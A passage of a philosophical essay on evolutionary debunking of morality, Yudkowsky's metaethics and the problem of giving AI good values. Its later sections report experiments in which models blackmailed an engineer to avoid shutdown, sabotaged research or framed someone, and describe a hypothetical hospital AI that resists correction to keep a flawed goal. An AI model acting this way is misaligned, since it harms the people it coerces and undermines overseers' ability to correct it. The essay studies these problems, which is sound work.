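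Street then asks realists how these pressures relate to the moral truth. If they say there is no relation, then relying on evolved values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. The boat might get there, but only by luck, so most moral beliefs are probably false. A realist may answer that people can steer by reflecting on their values. Street replies that reflecting on a value means testing it against other values, and if all of them came from the same source, people are sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. She takes this as a reason to give up realism. Yudkowsky makes a very similar point in his remark about unwinding one's unwinders, but he takes it as a reason to stop wishing for clean tools.

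Realists could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths. This is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks a rival is a better explanation. People who felt they should return favours gained partners, which would have helped them whether or not the feeling was correct. She compares such feelings to the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. The reflex links a circumstance to a useful response without representing any truth about what the person ought to do. The realist hypothesis adds moral truths to this explanation, and it's unclear what they help explain.

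The philosopher Katia Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, replies that arguments like Street's either discredit far more than moral beliefs or rely on beliefs they rule out. In one version, people should give up their moral beliefs because they have no independent reason to think them true. But people have no independent reason to trust their senses either. They can check their eyes against their ears, but if they set aside everything they learned by perception, including the theory of evolution, they have nothing left to check with.

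A better version of the debunking argument is that evolution gives people positive evidence that their moral beliefs are mistaken. The debunker then has to show that the beliefs evolution favours differ from the true ones. Vavova's example is racism. It may once have been adaptive to distrust people who looked different, but most people now think it wrong to discriminate against them, so here the adaptive belief differs from the true one. This example relies on the moral belief that racial discrimination is wrong. Debunkers who ask everyone to set aside all moral beliefs therefore can't use it, and they have no way to tell whether evolution led people to false moral beliefs.

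In *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, Klenk similarly notes that some circularity may be unavoidable in explaining why any class of beliefs is reliable, including mathematical beliefs. *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking* (2023) still defends the debunking argument that only a coincidence would have given people a reliable moral sense, and that such a coincidence probably didn't happen.

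Vavova shows that evolution doesn't prove people wrong about morality. But for Yudkowsky, being irrefutable isn't enough to make a loop good. When people use their senses to study their senses, they find out how light reaches the eye and why a creature with accurate sight would live longer. Realists who examine their moral beliefs in the same way can point out that survival is good and that selection favoured it. This describes a match between what is good and what selection favoured, but it doesn't explain how anyone came to detect a moral truth. By Yudkowsky's standard, the realist's loop is uncomfortably close to the sheet of paper.

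### What "right" refers to

Yudkowsky avoids this difficulty by denying that there is a separate moral truth for evolution to have tracked. In *The Meaning of Right* (late July 2008), he proposes that "right" stands for a question too large for anyone to write out in full. It begins with whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, and whether they control their own lives, and it also includes the arguments that would change a person's mind if they heard them. Evolution explains why humans ask this question rather than another, but the answer in a particular case depends on facts such as whether pulling a switch will save a child on the railway track.

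Yudkowsky insists that the question stays fixed even if people change. If someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, he might do it, but it would not be right, because "right" never meant "whatever I want at the moment". He made the same point about the species in "No License To Be Human", which followed the post on Löb's theorem. He argues there that doing the right thing is different from doing the human thing. The reason to save a child is that the child will live, and the fact that humans happen to care about children only explains why that reason moves them.

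This also gives the moral loop the structure Yudkowsky had recommended for beliefs. PA contains proofs but no axiom that its proofs are reliable, and his morality likewise has no rule that one should obey one's intuitions. He imagines a man who says that interracial marriage disgusts him and that this is his moral intuition. Yudkowsky would reply that such a marriage hurts no one if both partners consent, and he would let that argument be judged on its merits rather than report an intuition of his own.

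Yudkowsky invented the pebble-sorters to show what a different fixed question would look like. They are a species that cares only about piling pebbles into heaps of the correct sizes, which are the prime numbers. They might accept a heap of 91 at first, but they would reject it once someone laid it out in 7 rows of 13. So they can make mistakes and argue each other out of them, and 91 would not be prime even if they all came to love it. A human could agree with them about every heap without wanting to build one, just as a pebble-sorter could agree that the switch will save the child but see no point in pulling it. In Yudkowsky's view, humans and pebble-sorters don't disagree about what is right, because the pebble-sorters aren't asking about that.

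On Yudkowsky's view, a pill that changed everyone's values would not change what is right. Some of his readers called the view relativism and urged him to admit it. They thought that if "right" just names the human question, he should simply say that he prefers human values. But relativists usually hold that what is right varies with the speaker or the culture, so the pill would change it. Yudkowsky's "right" is more like the words philosophers call rigid. "Water" refers to H₂O even when someone describes an imaginary planet whose rivers contain something else. On this reading, "right" likewise refers to the same standard even when someone describes a world where everybody has taken the pill.

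That answers the charge as the readers put it, but part of their worry remains. The pebble-sorters' word for "correct" has a meaning as fixed as that of "right", and they could use it to condemn a human life spent without building heaps. In Yudkowsky's view, it is true that saving children is better than sorting pebbles, but human values settled the meaning of "better". He acknowledges that he "really can't give back" the morality some readers hoped for, one that would bind every possible mind.

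Street would probably count Yudkowsky as an ally. She points out that opponents of realism can accept that an act may be wrong even if someone thinks it right. They deny that moral truths are independent of the whole set of attitudes people hold or would hold on reflection, and for Yudkowsky those attitudes fix which question "right" refers to. This is also why her dilemma doesn't trouble him. If human values determined what "right" meant, he doesn't have to explain a lucky match between those values and moral truth.

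The account is less tidy when two humans disagree. Yudkowsky expects people's questions to overlap heavily because they share an evolved psychology. If three people find a pie, the thought of giving each a third will occur to all of them. He suggests that people who argue about morality are comparing rough guesses at what they would believe if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think.

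But one reader of the series pointed out that the order of the arguments might matter. A person who met one set of facts first might revise their standards, and then weigh the next set differently from someone who met them in the opposite order. If so, even one person's "right" may not refer to a single answer. Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed there would be only one outcome. The two gang members may also end up with different standards. If enough further argument would bring them to agree, at least one of them is mistaken now. Otherwise, each could be correct, because their quarrel about loyalty is partly about two slightly different questions.

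## What the argument implies for giving an AI its values

The two gang members share an evolved psychology, so each has some chance of persuading the other. An AI doesn't inherit that psychology. "Rebelling Within Nature" doesn't discuss AI, though its commenters do. But Yudkowsky says in "My Kind of Reflection" that his account of self-examination grew out of thinking about an AI that rewrites its own code. People can rarely do much about a feeling they dislike, but an AI that could edit its own program might change any part of itself, so a great deal would depend on how it decided what to change.

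### No judge inside the machine

People often told Yudkowsky that nobody could make an AI friendly, because an AI with access to its own code would delete any constraint. In *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008), he asks where the decision to delete it would come from. He thinks the objectors picture a program as a list of orders to a servant, who reads them and may refuse. He quotes stories about programming students who made a similar mistake. One wrote requests to the computer in a program's comments, which the machine skips, and asked how else it would know what to do. Another told the computer to print a total before calculating it, and expected it to put the steps in the right order. A reader pointed out that some programming languages let the computer work out the order. They can because their designers built that ability in, which supports Yudkowsky's point.

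Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that a friendly AI would be a selfish AI with a conscience holding it back. A program that computes which action to take has no natural impulses for a conscience to restrain. Its makers still don't need to foresee everything it does. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, played much better than its programmers, but its moves all followed from their code and the positions on the board.

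*Created Already In Motion* (2008) applies this to persuasion, starting from a dialogue by Lewis Carroll. The Tortoise accepts A, B, and the premise that if A and B are true then Z is true, but doesn't accept Z. Achilles keeps adding premises, and the Tortoise grants each one but still doesn't accept Z. Another premise won't help, because the Tortoise's mind lacks a process that adds Z to its beliefs.

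Yudkowsky thinks that acting on a belief also requires a built-in process. He invents the word "fuzzle" and imagines a mind that believes pulling a toddler off a train track is fuzzle, and that a toddler is on the track. The mind will still do nothing unless it has a process that turns "X is fuzzle" into an attempt to do X. Someone could prove to it that minds with this process are more fuzzle than minds without it. The proof would change nothing unless the mind already tended to replace its code with code it considered more fuzzle.

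Together with *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, these posts suggest the following argument:

1. No argument moves every possible mind.
2. An AI contains no hidden judge that a good argument could move when its program doesn't respond.
3. So an AI that reviews its goals will use the goals and ways of reasoning it already has.
4. So an AI will end up with good values only if it starts with good values, or with something that leads it to them.

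The builders don't need to know the right values in full. They could build an AI that learns, or one that inspects its own code and hands it back to them when it finds a fault. But they would still have to design the part that learns or inspects.

### An AI that reviews its own goal

Suppose a hospital gives an AI the goal of keeping the waiting list short. The AI finds that long forms make patients give up, so it sends out longer forms. Its builders are dismayed because they wanted patients to get treatment, so they write a new goal that also counts everyone who gave up.

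The AI predicts that next year's list will have 200 names if it keeps its old goal and 500 if it adopts the new one, because it would then stop sending the forms. It compares these futures using the goal it has when it chooses, so it prefers to keep that goal. It may fully understand that the builders regret the old goal, but their regret doesn't make the list shorter.

In general, if U is an agent's present measure of how good an outcome is, it will prefer a new goal only when

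U(future with the new goal) > U(future with the present goal).

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) examined this argument formally in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They concluded that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its current goal. An agent that judged each future by whatever goal it would have by then could adopt a goal that any waiting list satisfies, and count this as a great success. "Harmless" here means that the agent keeps the goal its designers gave it, so the hospital's AI, which was given the wrong goal, would keep that one.

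The hospital can still correct the AI as long as the AI can't prevent the correction. The AI in this example becomes dangerous only if it is capable enough to resist or deceive its builders and pursues something as definite as a short list. Neither condition follows from Yudkowsky's argument about minds in general.

### Builders who have no outside standpoint either

A commenter on "Rebelling Within Nature" asked how an evolved brain could be fit to decide what counts as friendly. Another replied that a hammer is the wrong tool for removing a screw but might work if one has nothing else. Yudkowsky accepts in his proposals that an AI's builders will make mistakes, and he tries to make those mistakes correctable.

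*Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which Yudkowsky published in 2001, describes an AI that treats its goals as guesses about what it should aim at. It takes what its programmers tell it as evidence, and it can be wrong about its goals as it can about anything else. It also considers how it came to have each goal, and counts a typing error or misunderstanding in that history against the goal. If the hospital's AI worked this way, it would treat "keep the list short" as its best guess at what the builders meant, and it would learn from their dismay that the guess was wrong.

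Yudkowsky lets the origin of an AI's goal count against the goal, but tells people not to judge their feelings that way. The two views are compatible because an AI's builders mean something by their instructions and can fail to convey it, whereas evolution had no intentions. But the builders still have to make the AI care about what they meant, and what they meant may itself be bad.

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine that Archimedes had built a lasting AI with the fixed moral code of ancient Greece, a society that took slavery for granted. To avoid this problem, the Greeks would have needed an AI that could recognise some later changes in morality as progress, even though Archimedes could not have told it which ones. Making the AI's values change at random would not have solved the problem.

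Yudkowsky had already proposed a way to do this in 2004, called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The AI would try to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought for longer and were more like the people they wish to be. It would then act on those wishes where they agree. He illustrates the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. Someone who knows the diamond is in box B doesn't help Fred by handing him box A.

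We can easily work out what Fred would want if he knew one more fact. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want the code of a friendly AI to look like. Fred would have to learn so much to answer that he would become a very different person.

The obvious objection is that the method of extrapolation isn't neutral. Someone has to decide whose wishes to include, which facts people would learn first, and how much agreement is enough. Two methods could produce different results from the same people, and the builders would have to choose between them using their own evolved values.

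Yudkowsky can reply that every method has this problem, because only a mind with no values to start from, his "ghost of perfect emptiness", could choose a neutral one. The proposal also lets people's extrapolated wishes change how the extrapolation is done, or replace it. If people would reject the builders' method after thinking about it, the AI should stop using it. The AI also acts only where people's wishes agree, so serious disagreement should lead it to do less.

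These replies make the choice of method less important, but it still matters. The first method determines whose considered wishes can overrule it. If it leaves out animals, for example, their interests count only as far as people would want them to. Two methods might also each lead people to endorse the one that was used, and then their endorsement wouldn't show which was better. Still, CEV gives the builders less power than writing their own opinions into the AI would, so people who disagree with the builders could reasonably prefer it.

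### Whether a wise AI would become good

Yudkowsky once hoped that none of this would be necessary. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, he says that in 1996 he was one of the people who wanted to build an AI free of human flaws and let it discover virtue by itself. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalls his faith that the Singularity, the expected arrival of minds smarter than human ones, would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost".

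Moral realists can defend the younger Yudkowsky. If reason can lead evolved minds to universal benevolence, as de Lazari-Radek and Singer think, an AI that reasoned better than people and had no relatives to favour might reach it more easily.

The claim that no argument moves every possible mind doesn't refute moral realism. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* (2013) responds to someone who had cited the claim as a decisive refutation. The claim also applies to mathematics and science, yet few people conclude that arithmetic is a matter of opinion. A commenter added that a mind that reasons "I don't want to die, this poison would kill me, so I should drink it" will soon die. Some arguments may still persuade every mind that can get by in the world.

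This helps with mathematics more than with morality. An AI that is bad at arithmetic will fail at most things it tries to do, but the hospital's AI can be indifferent to patients and still get its short list. It might even know which acts are right and have no wish to do them, just as a human can tell which of the pebble-sorters' heaps are correct without wanting to build any. Kantian realists would answer that a fully rational agent can't recognise a duty and remain unmoved. Yudkowsky's example of the toddler shows that something must connect judgement to action, but not that one could build an excellent reasoner without also building that connection.

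Yudkowsky holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently, which is known as the orthogonality thesis. He later distinguished two forms of it. In the weak form, for any feasible goal, such as making paperclips, there could be an agent that pursues it. In the strong form, that agent also needn't be twisted or inefficient. The argument about possible minds supports the weak form, which a moral realist can accept while expecting the AIs people actually build to turn out well.

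In *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith connects Yudkowsky's doubts about AI to his view of nature. Carlsmith repeats the example of the starving elephants and adds one of a mother crab eating her young. He calls Yudkowsky's attitude "deep atheism", which he defines in his next essay as a fundamental mistrust of both nature and bare intelligence. If nothing good arranged the world, there is no guarantee that understanding the world better will make a mind good. Carlsmith is sympathetic to much of this and also sceptical of moral realism.

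This leaves Yudkowsky relying on values that came from a process he mistrusts, as "Rebelling Within Nature" allows. But if small differences in values can have terrible results when a very powerful mind acts on them, other people's values are also worrying. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) works only if human wishes become similar enough as people learn more.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares returned to the question in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the article *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, they answer that an AI will fix whatever it regards as flaws. They grant that some people become kinder as they grow wiser, but argue that a more intelligent and disciplined serial killer is probably just more dangerous. People who become kinder often have a conflict between spite and the desire for harmony, which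 they settle in favour of harmony. An AI might instead have a conflict between two strange drives, which it would settle using its other strange drives.

The argument also makes the builders' task harder. If they gave an AI something like human curiosity, it might, on reflection, replace that curiosity with a more efficient calculation of what new information is worth. So the builders have to give the AI good values that will also survive its examination of itself.

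### Values learned from human writing

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an AI lacks human motives unless someone finds a way to put them in. But developers train today's language models on enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of sympathy and moral argument, so these models don't start from a random point among all possible minds. If a model picks up roughly human values from that writing, it might reflect on them much as a decent person would.

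In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) writes that he thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. He would find it a close call to choose between the CEV of Claude 3 Opus, a model made by his employer Anthropic, and that of a median human, and would probably pick Claude. But he is still very worried about later models.

Experiments now give some evidence about how well training can instil values. Anthropic found that, in a fictional scenario, models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, later tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. In tests where the model could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, it misbehaved 22% of the time.

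They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. They then tried conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This worked as well as the largest set of examples resembling the test, which had cut the rate to about 1%. It used about one twenty-eighth as much text and also improved the model's behaviour on a broader set of tests.

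In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% using stories about AIs that behave well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. In a smaller model, the benefits lasted through further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

Training adjusts a network until it produces text like the examples, whatever its earlier preferences, so the success of giving reasons doesn't show that a good argument can persuade an AI. The results suggest that a model generalizes more broadly when trained on explanations than when trained on examples of good conduct alone, at least if it has already learned from human writing how people give moral reasons.

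They also weaken the hope that human writing passes on human values by itself. Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came mainly from gaps in safety training. In unfamiliar situations, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, probably including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Human writing gives a model both villains and heroes to imitate, just as evolution produced both Huxley's thief and his philanthropist.

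OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) had less encouraging results. It compared three versions of a model. Before training them to reason, the researchers gave one version 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, gave another the same number about AIs that behave badly, and gave the third neither. The versions differed as expected on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. On more realistic tests, the versions given good and bad documents didn't differ consistently, although the good documents did lead to less blackmail. The results don't contradict Anthropic's, since OpenAI used different documents and left out safety training, but together they show that stories about good AIs aren't a reliable remedy.

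Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside models, says that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Even after Claude was trained on the constitution, its answers about what "Claude" believes differed from its answers about what it believes itself. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model hasn't fully adopted the character. Such a model resembles the mind that knows what is fuzzle but doesn't act on it, although a difference between two sets of answers is weak evidence about why a model acts as it does.

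None of these experiments let an AI choose its own values, so they can't show whether it would keep good ones. But one part of the Anthropic work resembles the self-correction Yudkowsky recommends to people. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice the researchers used to train it, then reread each conversation with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote its answer. The trained model misbehaved about 1% of the time, compared with 19% without the rewriting. So a model with serious faults helped to correct them, but people wrote the standard it used and chose the tests.
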